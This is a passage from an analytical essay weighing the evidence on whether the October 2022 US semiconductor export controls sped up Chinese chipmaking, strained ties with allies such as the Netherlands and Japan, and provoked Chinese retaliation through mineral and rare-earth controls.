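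### What changed afterwards?

The 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) support package that Reuters reported in December 2022 is poor evidence that the October rules led to extra spending. Although it looked like a direct response to the rules, Beijing never announced it, and Bloomberg reported in January 2023 that the plan was on pause, as CSIS notes.

The Big Fund's third phase is better evidence, since it went ahead. It began in 2024 with about $47.5 billion, according to a commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation. Whether that is more than China would have spent anyway depends on the trend before it, and published figures for the second phase differ. Allen gives $35 billion. Three economists at the European Commission's research centre, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, give $28 billion. If the third phase had exceeded the second by the same percentage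 as the second exceeded the first, the fund would have looked like this:

| Phase of the fund | Allen's figures | Bonnet and colleagues' figures |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2014 | $21 billion | $20 billion |
| Second, 2019 | $35 billion | $28 billion |
| Third, projected from the first two | $58 billion | $39 billion |
| Third, actual, 2024 | $47.5 billion | $47.5 billion |

China spent less than the earlier trend would suggest on Allen's figures, and more on the Commission's. Two phases are hardly enough to establish a trend, so neither projection is reliable, but the conflicting results do show that the headline number is little help in judging the controls' effect. The third phase also came five years after the second, the same gap as between the first two.

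Changes in how chip investment in China is spent may be more informative than changes in the total. Early in 2025, overall investment dipped slightly while spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 percent, according to The Cipher Brief, an American security news site. The controls restrict China's access to this equipment, so the shift could be a response to them. It could also be an ordinary stage in a building programme, when newly built factories need machines.

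CSIS reports that Chinese companies that use older chips are switching to domestic suppliers because they fear new allied controls, because the government is pressing them to switch, and because Chinese products have become competitive. Only the fear is clearly an effect of foreign controls. China's capacity to make older and commodity chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, and most of those years came before the October 2022 rules.

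### Blacklisted companies and their suppliers

Economists usually deal with a missing alternative history by finding a comparison group that a policy did not affect:

estimated effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

The difference-in-differences method works if the group affected by a policy and the comparison group would have changed by the same amount without it. The method is hard to apply to the October rules because they covered all of China, and no other country is similar enough to serve as a comparison. Researchers have therefore compared companies or products, often using older and narrower restrictions.

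In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied what happens to American suppliers when the US government blacklists their Chinese customers. They identified 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes on three Commerce Department lists and matched them to a database of who supplies whom. They compared each affected supplier with unaffected ones of similar size in the same industry.

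The affected suppliers stopped selling to the blacklisted customers, as Washington intended. They also became more likely to drop other Chinese customers, probably because they feared those customers would pass the goods on. Over the next three years they found no new customers, at home or in friendly countries, to make up for the loss. Their shares fell by 2.5 percent relative to the level expected from the wider market's movements, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Revenue, profitability and employment also fell.

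Blacklisted Chinese companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers. Their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more if the controls did not apply to them. These results support the claim that restrictions send orders to Chinese firms, which is part of what critics meant by more Chinese effort. The results do not measure the quality of the new suppliers' products.

They also support part of the case for a net loss to the United States. But the $130 billion is a one-time fall in the suppliers' market value, not a yearly loss of income, and it may partly reflect investors' fear of further restrictions. Crosignani and colleagues did not put a value on the security gained in return.

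*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses financial records of public and private Chinese firms from 2012 to 2024 to compare firms blacklisted on the Entity List with firms that were not. All three researchers work at MITRE, a research organisation that serves the American government. Listing cut revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. It had no significant effect on solvency, so the typical listed firm survived.

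These results can be consistent with the New York Fed's, because a company can replace some of its American suppliers and still end up much smaller. However, the US government does not choose its targets at random. A blacklisted firm may also move its business into a new company with another name. Albertson and colleagues could not track such companies systematically, so they may have counted some business as lost when it had only moved.

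Their paper also reviews several studies in which blacklisted Chinese firms filed more patents or raised their research intensity, meaning research spending as a share of revenue. Research intensity is a treacherous measure here. If a firm's revenue falls by 58 percent and it spends exactly as much on research as before, its intensity rises to:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 2.4 times the old level

The firm would look far more innovative without having hired a single extra engineer. Patent counts avoid this problem, though they have others.

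### Machines from Europe and Japan

Bonnet and colleagues came closest to testing the October rules directly. They used monthly trade figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for 32 categories of chips, equipment and related goods exported by the United States, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia. They compared exports of restricted products to China with exports of unrestricted products and exports to unrestricted destinations, before and after four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023.

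This is the research behind Klement's figure of a 22 to 36 percent fall in American chip exports to China. Bonnet and colleagues prefer the lower estimate, but its margin of error runs from roughly no change to a fall of 39 percent. They also expressed the fall as the export tax that would have had the same effect, assuming that each 1 percent rise in price cuts sales by 5 percent:

22 percent ÷ 5 ≈ 4 percent

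The trade categories are broad, and most of the chips in them were never restricted, so a tax of only 4 percent is consistent with a near-ban on Nvidia's best chips.

The larger effect was on chipmaking equipment. Exports of restricted equipment to China from the other countries rose by 66 percent, or about $11 billion a year. European exports more than doubled and Japanese exports rose by 65 percent. The October 2022 round alone was associated with a 28 percent rise. The increase became clear about eight months after a restriction. The estimates show no lasting increase in the other countries' chip exports, so, contrary to Klement's summary, these countries did not make up for the lost American chips.

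The comparison accounts for worldwide changes in demand for a product and changes in China's total trade with each country, but not for a boom in Chinese demand for chipmaking equipment in particular. If Beijing's subsidies caused such a boom in 2023, the comparison would wrongly count it as an effect of the American controls. Restricted and unrestricted exports had moved together before the rules, which makes this error less likely but does not rule it out. Chinese fabs were also rushing to buy equipment before Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports, so some purchases may have come early.

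American equipment exports did not fall significantly, which seems to contradict the forecasts of heavy losses for American toolmakers. But if Chinese fabs were buying far more from non-American suppliers, American firms may have kept their existing sales while missing most of the growth in Chinese demand.

Bonnet and colleagues also checked whether Chinese output fell. China's share of world chip production dipped slightly after the later rounds and rose sharply during 2023, probably because fabs planned years earlier were opening. Its exports of restricted chip products fell, so the extra output seems to have stayed in China. They had no breakdown by node, so they could not tell whether the controls had held back China's most advanced chips.

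These results are good evidence that early gaps in the controls let China keep buying machines and that foreign competitors profited, but weak evidence that the controls made Chinese chipmakers more capable. A Chinese fab that replaces an American machine with a Japanese one has avoided some of the harm, but it is no more capable than it would have been with the American machine.

The most recent study, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper of October 2026 by Jingting Fan, Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão, compares American controls with controls that several countries impose together. It combines American licensing data with a model of production and trade. *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together* (Nordqvist 2026) reports the main result, that coordinated controls cut the target countries' imports of restricted goods substantially more than American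 controls alone. The study measures these effects against a run of the model without controls, so the estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how easily buyers switch suppliers. The result supports those who warned in 2022 that acting alone would waste much of the effect. The study covers trade in restricted goods generally and does not estimate whether controls speed up Chinese invention.

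### Research and patents after an earlier ban

The strongest evidence that export controls can make Chinese firms more inventive comes from a 2007 US rule. It required licences for certain civilian goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were going to the Chinese military. Officials first proposed to cover 77 product categories, then dropped 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products and compares them with firms that had imported only products in the dropped categories.

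After the restrictions, affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by almost 90 percent of their earlier average. Their imports of these goods from the whole world fell by 55 percent, so suppliers in other countries did not make up the loss. Relative to the comparison firms, their research spending rose by 49 percent, their patent applications by 41 percent and their number of active inventors by 30 percent. The increase came mainly from firms not owned by the state.

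Chinese suppliers of the restricted products responded even more strongly. Their patent applications related to those products rose by 361 percent, with no significant increase in their other patents. This is close to the mechanism Matt Sheehan described in 2022, in which a ban gives Chinese suppliers the customers they had lacked.

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to the October rules. Officials dropped the 18 categories after considering their military value, the size of American exports and whether other countries sold them, so the firms in the two groups may already have been on different paths. For instance, Beijing may have been giving more research money to firms in militarily useful fields. Liu and colleagues partly address this by controlling for firms' earlier growth, research and patents. The method can also exaggerate the national gain. If affected firms hired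 their new inventors away from the comparison firms, the gap between the groups would widen without China gaining any inventors.

The biggest difference between the 2007 rule and the October 2022 rules is the goods they covered. The 2007 rule covered scattered items, mostly machinery and electrical equipment, while the October rules restricted several steps of chipmaking, one of the hardest manufacturing processes in the world. Additional research is more likely to produce a substitute for an industrial component than for an ASML lithography machine. China's progress since 2022 is consistent with this, as it has been fast in etching and cleaning tools and slow in lithography.

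Liu and colleagues' findings are strong evidence that controls can increase Chinese effort. They also make a gain in capability more plausible, but a patent application does not show that a firm has something better than what it used to import.

Patent applications can also show whether less knowledge is reaching China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares applications in technologies affected by American restrictions with applications in other fields. American applicants filed 12 to 40 percent fewer patents in China in the affected fields. Applications from China and third countries showed no comparable fall. Chinese engineers can learn how an invention works from a patent published in any country, so they probably lost less knowledge than these numbers suggest. The fall may mostly reflect American companies losing interest in a market where they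 could no longer sell.

### Did American companies lose the money for research?

Industry had predicted that American companies would lose Chinese sales, then cut research, then fall behind. The first step clearly happened for some of them. *US firms pay price for Trump's China tariffs, export controls, study finds* (Seth, 2026) reports the results of the US-China Business Council's annual survey, published in June 2026 with answers from 175 member companies. Nearly half said American export controls and sanctions affected them. Of those, about 61 percent said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors, up five percentage points from 2025. That is about three in ten of all respondents.

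The council is an interested party, and members with a grievance may be more likely to answer. The survey is decent evidence that the losses are real, but it helps little in estimating their size because it counts the firms that lost sales without giving the amounts, and it covers all kinds of exports.

The second step is less certain. The technology policy institute ITIF (2025), which opposed the ban on Nvidia's H20, argues that chip companies need worldwide sales to pay for each new generation of products. Writers at Lawfare cite many economic studies finding that firms spend more on research when they can sell to a larger market. This is generally true, but the worldwide AI boom greatly enlarged the market for advanced chips in the same years, so a company could lose its Chinese customers and still have more money for research than before.

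Direct measurements of the controls' effects conflict. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2024 CSIS analysis by Andreas Schumacher that found no harm to innovation across thirty firms, but that is a small sample, and two years is a short time in an industry that plans products long in advance. Bonnet and colleagues cite research by Anwar that found American suppliers of restricted goods became less innovative, while Chinese firms that had relied on American imports became more innovative. Crosignani and colleagues found that affected suppliers' revenue fell but their capital spending did not fall significantly, and took this as a sign that the firms' long-term opportunities had not changed much.

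Firms may also lose business that the controls don't cover. Basker and Kamal (2026), in *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau's research centre, studied American restrictions on exports to Russia in 2014. Affected companies exported less of their other products, sold less to other countries and paid out less in wages. The paper shows that export restrictions can hurt a firm beyond the restricted sales, but Russia was a much smaller customer than China, so the results can't tell us how large these losses were under the chip controls.

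The evidence indicates that the controls cost American firms money, though much less than the 37 percent of revenue that Boston Consulting Group had projected for a complete ban. None of these studies estimates what the United States gained by restricting China's computing power, so the claim that the United States ended up worse off overall remains a judgement.

### Can the controls both speed China up and hold it back?

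CSIS has published work on several sides of this dispute. According to *Balancing the Ledger*, the controls limited China's access to equipment for the next generation of chips, but China invested more in advanced chips and American firms lost market share. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* calls China's response an "all-out effort" to innovate and end its dependence on foreigners. In the debate *Back & Forth 5*, one contributor called the controls "a self-inflicted wound" because they reduce American leverage and make China more independent.

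*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026), the most recent of these assessments, is more restrained. It concludes that the controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Some people cite this as a verdict of failure, but if the controls are still delaying China, they have not yet backfired by making China more capable, though they may have other faults.

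Allen, who defends the controls, wrote in 2023 that they had set back SMIC, Biren, the memory maker YMTC and the lithography company SMEE by years. SMIC's 7 nm phone chip appeared only months later, so he probably overstated the damage, at least to SMIC. But his argument for the policy does not depend on that claim. He reasoned that if China was going to pursue independence no matter what, Washington could no longer talk it out of trying and had to make sure that it failed.

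ITIF argues that the controls sped up China's efforts to close the gap. Its example is Huawei's Ascend processor, which TSMC made in 2019. But the 2020 restrictions forced Huawei to switch to a Chinese manufacturer, so the example is weak evidence about the October 2022 rules.

Some of this disagreement disappears once speed and position are separated. A ban could knock China back at first and then make it advance faster than it otherwise would. If so:

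years until China is ahead of where it would have been = initial setback in years ÷ extra speed

The controls could speed up Chinese chipmaking, as critics say, and still leave it behind where it would have been without them, as defenders say. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the controls set China back three years and then made its progress 20 percent faster. It would gain a fifth of a year each year and need 15 years, until about 2037, to make up the loss. If the setback were one year and the extra speed 25 percent, it would need four years and catch up by late 2026.

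The controls' effect probably differs between parts of the industry. Chinese makers of etching and cleaning tools gained the most from diverted orders, so the controls may already have left them better off than they would have been otherwise. The critics' argument is weaker for Huawei's AI chips, because American restrictions helped cause the memory shortage that limited Huawei's output in 2026. Huawei gained customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but they bring little immediate benefit while it cannot make enough chips for the customers it already has.

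## Did the controls strain relations with US allies?

The United States could not keep chipmaking machines out of China by itself, because Dutch and Japanese companies sold them too. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist, and Emily Kilcrease of CNAS, a former American trade official, based their criticism of the October 2022 controls on this problem in *The Illusion of Controls* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). They argued that countries cannot easily use others' dependence on them as a weapon, especially in supply chains. They were responding to commentators who had compared America's hold on chip supplies to its hold on the dollar, which Washington uses to shut governments and individuals out of the financial system. A bank that loses access to dollars has almost no alternative, but a chip factory that loses an American machine may find a foreign company that can build a similar one, if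 that company's government allows the sale.

Days later, Kilcrease called the unilateral rules a "risky gamble" in *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (War on the Rocks, 2023). Like Rasser and Wolf in December, she warned that foreign firms might "backfill", or replace, the American technology that China could no longer buy. European officials had already rebuked Washington for dictating export policy, and a large South Korean company had called the controls "painful".

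Defenders of the rules saw the same danger. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from March 2023, explains how the US acting alone could have "backfired disastrously". Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had mostly avoided the kinds of machine that American firms dominated, because developing a rival would cost billions and win few customers. Once the American firms had to leave the Chinese market, a newcomer could have it to itself, which might justify the investment. It could then compete with the Americans elsewhere. CSIS thought China would probably need decades to replace the American machines alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

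The disagreement was over whether to persuade the allies before imposing the controls. CSIS gave two reasons for not waiting: Chinese companies were buying machines as fast as they could, and Washington wanted to show that it would bear costs before asking others to. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Matthew Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser under President Trump, compared the American sacrifice to a "down payment". He too thought Washington had to bring in the allies soon.

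### Why the allies saw it differently

Europe and Japan each accounted for 24 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment in 2024, against 41 percent for the United States, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. The allies therefore had a lot of business to lose, though the risk varied between companies. The Diplomat (2023) reported that ASMI, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, said the American rules would affect 40 percent of its sales in China. China brought in 16 percent of ASMI's revenue, so the affected sales were about 6 percent of the total. But Clete Willems, a former White House trade official, testified that Dutch and Japanese companies had at first suggested the rules would help their business in China, according to WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*.

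Governments also disagreed about how dangerous China was. Alan Estevez, who ran American export controls, said the United States would "not balance trade with national security". In 2023 CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, contrasted this with opinion in the EU, where the public in all but four countries saw China as an ally or a necessary partner.

Even willing allies had weaker legal powers than Washington, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 report by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston. Most allies base their export controls on international agreements, chiefly the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Adding an item to the Wassenaar list requires the consent of all 42 members, including Russia, and can take three years. The arrangement's founding document also rules out targeting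 any one country. No ally has a real equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule, and Japan's blacklist covers only companies linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

The Netherlands and Japan found legal grounds for new controls once they decided to act. The Dutch used a public security clause in EU law, and the Japanese used a 1949 trade law. Allen and Goldston conclude that a lack of legal powers alone cannot explain why allies did less than Washington wanted. Their willingness to act and their capacity to enforce controls also mattered.

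### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a deal on 27 January 2023, less than four months after the American rules came out. They never published it, probably to avoid provoking Beijing, and some officials preferred to call it an "understanding". Sources told CSIS that it restricted sales of advanced lithography machines and committed the Dutch and Japanese to stop their companies from replacing banned American equipment. Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice* says it targeted tools for making logic chips at 14 nm and below. The Dutch had already stopped licensing EUV sales to China in 2019, after resisting American pressure for a time, so the difficult negotiations were over DUV.

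Japan's rules took effect on 23 July 2023 and required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch rules followed on 1 September and covered ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines and some deposition tools. Neither government named China as the target. ASML had licences to keep shipping the newly restricted machines until the end of 2023, so its Chinese customers had almost 15 months from the American announcement in October 2022 to take delivery.

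Willems feared that the deal with Japan and the Netherlands might be a "Pyrrhic victory" if the allies left out important parts of the American rules. In *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025), Kilcrease called the agreement a political success and a milestone because the three countries had imposed joint controls in peacetime to address a problem specific to China. But neither ally had matched every American control. Dutch and Japanese engineers, for instance, could still work in advanced Chinese fabs.

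In October 2023 Washington filled a gap in the Dutch rules itself by claiming authority over lithography machines with any American content, however small, if they were going to advanced Chinese fabs. This covered two older ASML models that the Dutch rules had left out. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own export licenses for those models, which tightened Dutch policy and returned the decisions to The Hague. It added more measuring and inspection equipment to its controls in April 2025. Taiwan had announced early that it would help enforce the American rules, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own control list.

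The prediction that allies would leave the United States to act alone was wrong for the countries that mattered most. Kilcrease had presented that possibility as a danger to avoid and had recommended roughly what the Biden administration then did. The outcome supports her advice at least as much as it supports the administration's decision to act first.

### What China bought in the meantime

The warning about foreign sales was more accurate. The industry association SEMI put spending on chipmaking equipment in China at about $28 billion in 2022, $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024. Spending in the rest of the world fell from about $79 billion to $68 billion over the same period. ASML's annual reports show how much the company came to depend on Chinese customers. The last two figures below come from CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* and Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill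 to curb ASML sales* (2026).

| Year | China's share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 36% |
| 2025 | 27% |
| 2026 (company's expectation) | about 20% |

ASML's sales to China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024. The allies' delay explains only part of this increase. China's share of ASML's sales was highest in 2024, after the Dutch rules had taken effect, so most of that year's sales to China must have been machines the rules still allowed. The allies' decision to leave those machines unrestricted probably mattered more than their delay.

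ASML gave another explanation in 2023, saying it had been filling less than half of its Chinese customers' orders during the global chip shortage and caught up when customers elsewhere postponed deliveries. The American company Applied Materials also sold more to China, whose share of its revenue rose from 28 percent in its 2022 financial year to 37 percent two years later. Much of the equipment was for making older chips, and none of the three governments was trying to stop those sales.

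The backfilling that critics feared therefore happened in a milder form. The European Commission's economists found that European and Japanese companies sold far more of the machines they already made. But these companies do not seem to have developed replacements for the American machines that Washington had banned.

Blaming the whole delay on the decision to act alone is also unfair. If Washington had waited until all three countries were ready, Chinese fabs could have spent those months buying American machines as well. A joint start would have reduced these purchases only if the allies had agreed much faster in private than they did under public pressure. Perhaps they would have, but talks before October 2022 had not produced an agreement.

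### South Korea's factories in China

South Korea's problem was that its chipmakers had factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi, and the two companies produced about 40 percent of their memory chips in China, according to CEPA. These plants need a steady supply of American tools and parts, so they could have gradually become outdated if the October rules were interpreted strictly.

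Washington gave both companies one-year permits within days. Estevez said in February 2023 that a later arrangement would probably cap how advanced their Chinese plants could become. In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced the yearly permits with standing permission to import approved equipment. In 2025 it announced that it would withdraw that permission, and Reuters reported that December that the companies had received annual licences for 2026 instead.

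These waivers kept a dispute from causing a break in relations, but they also left billions of dollars of Korean investment dependent on an annual American decision. In December 2024 the Commerce Department also claimed authority over foreign chipmaking equipment containing any chip made with American tools. Allen and Goldston point out that practically every chip in the world is made with such tools. The department exempted more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

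The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies made in volume, two of them Korean. South Korea mostly tolerated the American controls but, unlike the Netherlands and Japan, did not join them.

### The Cold War precedent

Washington had organised its allies before to keep technology from a rival. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which was not based on a treaty, operated from January 1950 until 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* recounts that they met in Paris to agree on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and, after the first few months, from China too.

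*Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, uses this history as a warning about the chip controls. CoCom's lists kept growing, partly because civilian technology also had military uses and partly because politicians attacked any sale that seemed to help Moscow. Longer lists hurt more companies, which gave allies more reason to ask for exceptions. During the détente of the 1970s, members requested thousands of exceptions a year. The United States obtained exceptions for its own companies, which encouraged other members to do the same.

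The best-known violation came about in a similar way. The Japanese company Toshiba had turned down Soviet requests for advanced milling machines, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg then sold the Soviets machines for making quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to track. A company or country that refuses to sell can easily look foolish if its competitors sell anyway.

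The United States now risks repeating this mistake. It asks the Dutch and Japanese to give up sales of machines to China, yet it has approved Nvidia's sales of the H20 and H200 there in return for a fee. Allies may reasonably wonder why their companies should lose business over a threat that the United States is willing to overlook.

CoCom also shows that bad feeling need not end cooperation, since its members quarrelled for four decades and it still functioned. One Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. That effect is hard to isolate from other causes, above all the Soviet economy's inability to use foreign technology, a weakness China does not share.

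Coordinating export controls with allies is in some ways harder now than it was during the Cold War, because China trades far more with America's allies than the Soviet Union did and threatens them less directly. But Pottinger, who wanted a new CoCom, stressed that a handful of companies, mostly in three countries, control the most important machines, an advantage the old CoCom lacked. Three governments can settle a dispute over DUV machines more easily than seventeen can agree on thousands of products, which may be why the 2023 agreement came so quickly.

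Washington had less success when it tried to force its allies to comply. In June 1982 President Reagan extended American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to cover European companies that used American technology. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy objected, and their companies kept delivering equipment. Reagan lifted the sanctions that November.

### From persuasion to threats

The Biden administration had usually kept the threat of extending American law in reserve while it negotiated. It had also earned some goodwill by working closely with Europe and Japan on sanctions against Russia, which Kilcrease thinks helped with the chip controls. By 2026 much of that goodwill was gone, probably in good part because of American tariffs. CNAS (2026) noted in April that allies had been through a difficult period in American trade policy.

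A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, showed how quickly American rules could draw in an ally. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a firm already on it, though it later suspended the rule. According to CSIS, American pressure connected with the rule helped prompt the Dutch government to take control of Nexperia. China's retaliation then disrupted car production as far away as Mexico. The dispute involved simple, older chips rather than the advanced ones targeted in October 2022.

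The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill later introduced in Congress, names five Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC, Huawei and CXMT. It would cut their plants off from foreign equipment, servicing and technical support. Allies would have 150 days to show progress towards matching controls. If they failed, the Commerce Department would use the foreign direct product rule to impose the restrictions on their companies, according to Senator Ricketts's office (2026). The Senate version puts more emphasis on incentives than the House version, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* finds the two identical in substance. In theory, a company such as ASML that defied the law could lose access to American technology, be fined and have assets seized.

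The deadline is short compared with the time allies took in 2023. After the January understanding, Japan took 177 days to bring its rules into force and the Netherlands took 217, even though both governments had already agreed to act. Supporters of the bill can answer that years of negotiation still left ASML free to service machines in China. CNAS reports that experts think China would struggle to keep its lithography equipment running without that service.

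Dutch ministers lobbied against the MATCH Act in Washington in June, but the Netherlands joined an American-led chip pact that same month, so it was still willing to work with the United States. Dutch officials became more critical in the autumn. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, argued during talks in Beijing that Washington must not dictate Dutch export policy, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch Foreign Minister in Beijing* (2026) reported. The next day the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell. Parliament then wrote to Congress to warn that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect. Prime Minister Rob Jetten, appearing with the French president in Paris, called the bill "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider's *Dutch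 parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)).

Part of this is ordinary lobbying for the country's most valuable company. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk. But the Dutch are also angry about who sets the rules. They accepted costly limits in 2019 and 2023, when they could issue the rules under their own law, and tightened them further in 2024. As CSIS points out, a demand written into American legislation is harder for them to accept than an arrangement they have negotiated.

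The October 2022 controls are only indirectly to blame for strained relations with US allies. They caused complaints but no lasting break, and within a year the two most important allies had issued their own controls. They also set a precedent for Washington to extend its chip rules to foreign companies first and seek agreement afterwards, and the MATCH Act would add a deadline to that approach. If the critics' forecast of strained alliances comes fully true, the cause will be this later escalation, combined with the tariffs.

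Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by early December. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, had relayed a report that the Senate's annual defence bill would include it. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip restrictions for the final defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If the MATCH Act becomes law, the Dutch government plans to consider countermeasures with the rest of the EU and to ask Washington not to enforce it, according to a Reuters report cited in Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

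## Did the controls worsen the rivalry between the United States and China?

Critics of the October 2022 rules predicted that China would retaliate, that the two governments would find it harder to cooperate on the dangers of AI, and that a war over Taiwan would become more likely. China did retaliate, but its most damaging measures came later, in disputes over tariffs and blacklists. The two governments kept talking about AI and reached a few modest agreements. It is much harder to tell whether the risk of war changed.

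Relations were already poor when the rules came out in October 2022. The two countries had been in a trade war since 2018. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and China responded by firing missiles into the waters around the island, cancelling several military meetings and suspending talks on climate change. In February 2023 an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the United States, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken put off a trip to Beijing until June. Any estimate of how much the chip rules harmed relations has to exclude the effects of these events.

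### Retaliation, slow and then fast

China did little in the first few months, a response that CSIS called "relatively muted". China criticised the rules at diplomatic meetings and, in December 2022, filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. The complaint had little chance of changing American policy, because the United States could block an unfavourable ruling by appealing to the organisation's appeals body, which had lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019.

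China first acted against an American chipmaker in the spring of 2023, when its internet regulator opened a security review of the memory-chip maker Micron. On 21 May the regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. Micron warned that it could lose about half its sales to customers based in China, or a little over a tenth of its total revenue. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China.

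Most of the measures that followed came within days or weeks of an American or allied move:

| Announced | Chinese measure | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | The Netherlands had published its lithography rules |
| October 2023 | Export licences for more types of graphite | Washington had tightened its chip rules |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Washington had restricted high-bandwidth memory and blacklisted 140 organisations |
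| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | President Trump had announced worldwide tariffs |
| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls that also covered foreign-made goods | Washington had extended its blacklist to companies' affiliates |
| June 2026 | Export controls on 10 American companies | The Pentagon had listed Alibaba, Baidu and others as military companies |

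The first three rows of the table are the best evidence that chip controls provoked retaliation, although the October 2022 rules led to those Chinese measures only indirectly, through the allied rules and American updates that followed. Tariffs explain the fourth row, China's April 2025 restrictions on rare earths, much better than chip controls do. China would probably have imposed those restrictions even without the October 2022 rules.

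China's early mineral controls did limited damage. Gallium is used in radar and fast-switching electronics, and germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre. China produced nearly all the world's raw gallium and more than half its germanium. Its exports of both fell to almost nothing in August 2023, when it began requiring export licences, and later partly recovered. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on both metals would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about 0.01% of its annual output.

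Traders apparently evaded the December 2024 ban by sending Chinese antimony to the United States through other countries. Reuters found in 2025 that American imports of the metal from Thailand and Mexico had jumped. Nvidia's restricted chips reached China in much the same way.

One of the more precise forecasts came from Zhang Hexun, the *EE Times China* columnist, who predicted that China might one day ban exports of its own technology in return. China did so little more than a year later, in December 2023, when it prohibited exports of technology for processing rare earths.

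### Why rare earths gave China a chokepoint

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Most are fairly common in the earth's crust, but they occur together, and separating them takes hundreds of repeated chemical steps. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium let a magnet keep its strength when it gets hot, so carmakers and weapons makers depend on them. A motor may contain only a few dollars' worth, but the manufacturer cannot finish the motor without it.

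The low price of rare earths helps explain why other countries gave up the industry. Separation plants are expensive and polluting, and the world market is small, so a new company has little to gain by competing with established Chinese firms. China controls more than 70 percent of rare-earth production and nearly 90 percent of refining capacity, according to *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response* (Kok, 2026). The only active American rare-earth mine, Mountain Pass in California, produces more than 10 percent of the world's supply, but until 2025 its owner, MP Materials, had one customer, the Chinese company Shenghe, and the United States relied on China to process the ore.

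The licences of April 2025 cut China's exports of rare-earth magnets within weeks. Exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week because it could not get enough magnets. No Chinese response to the chip controls had stopped an American factory in this way.

In October 2025 China went further and claimed authority over goods made in other countries. Its new rules copied two American methods. One resembled the foreign direct product rule and covered rare-earth materials and magnets that foreigners made with certain Chinese technology. The other set a limit on Chinese content. A foreign-made product on the control list would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of its value:

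$200,000 product × 0.1 percent = $200 of Chinese material

The usual American limit for goods going to China is 25 percent, or $50,000 for a $200,000 product, although Washington had already cut it to zero for some lithography machines. Beijing also promised case-by-case review for rare earths used to make logic chips at 14 nm or below, which is close to one of the cut-offs the United States chose in October 2022.

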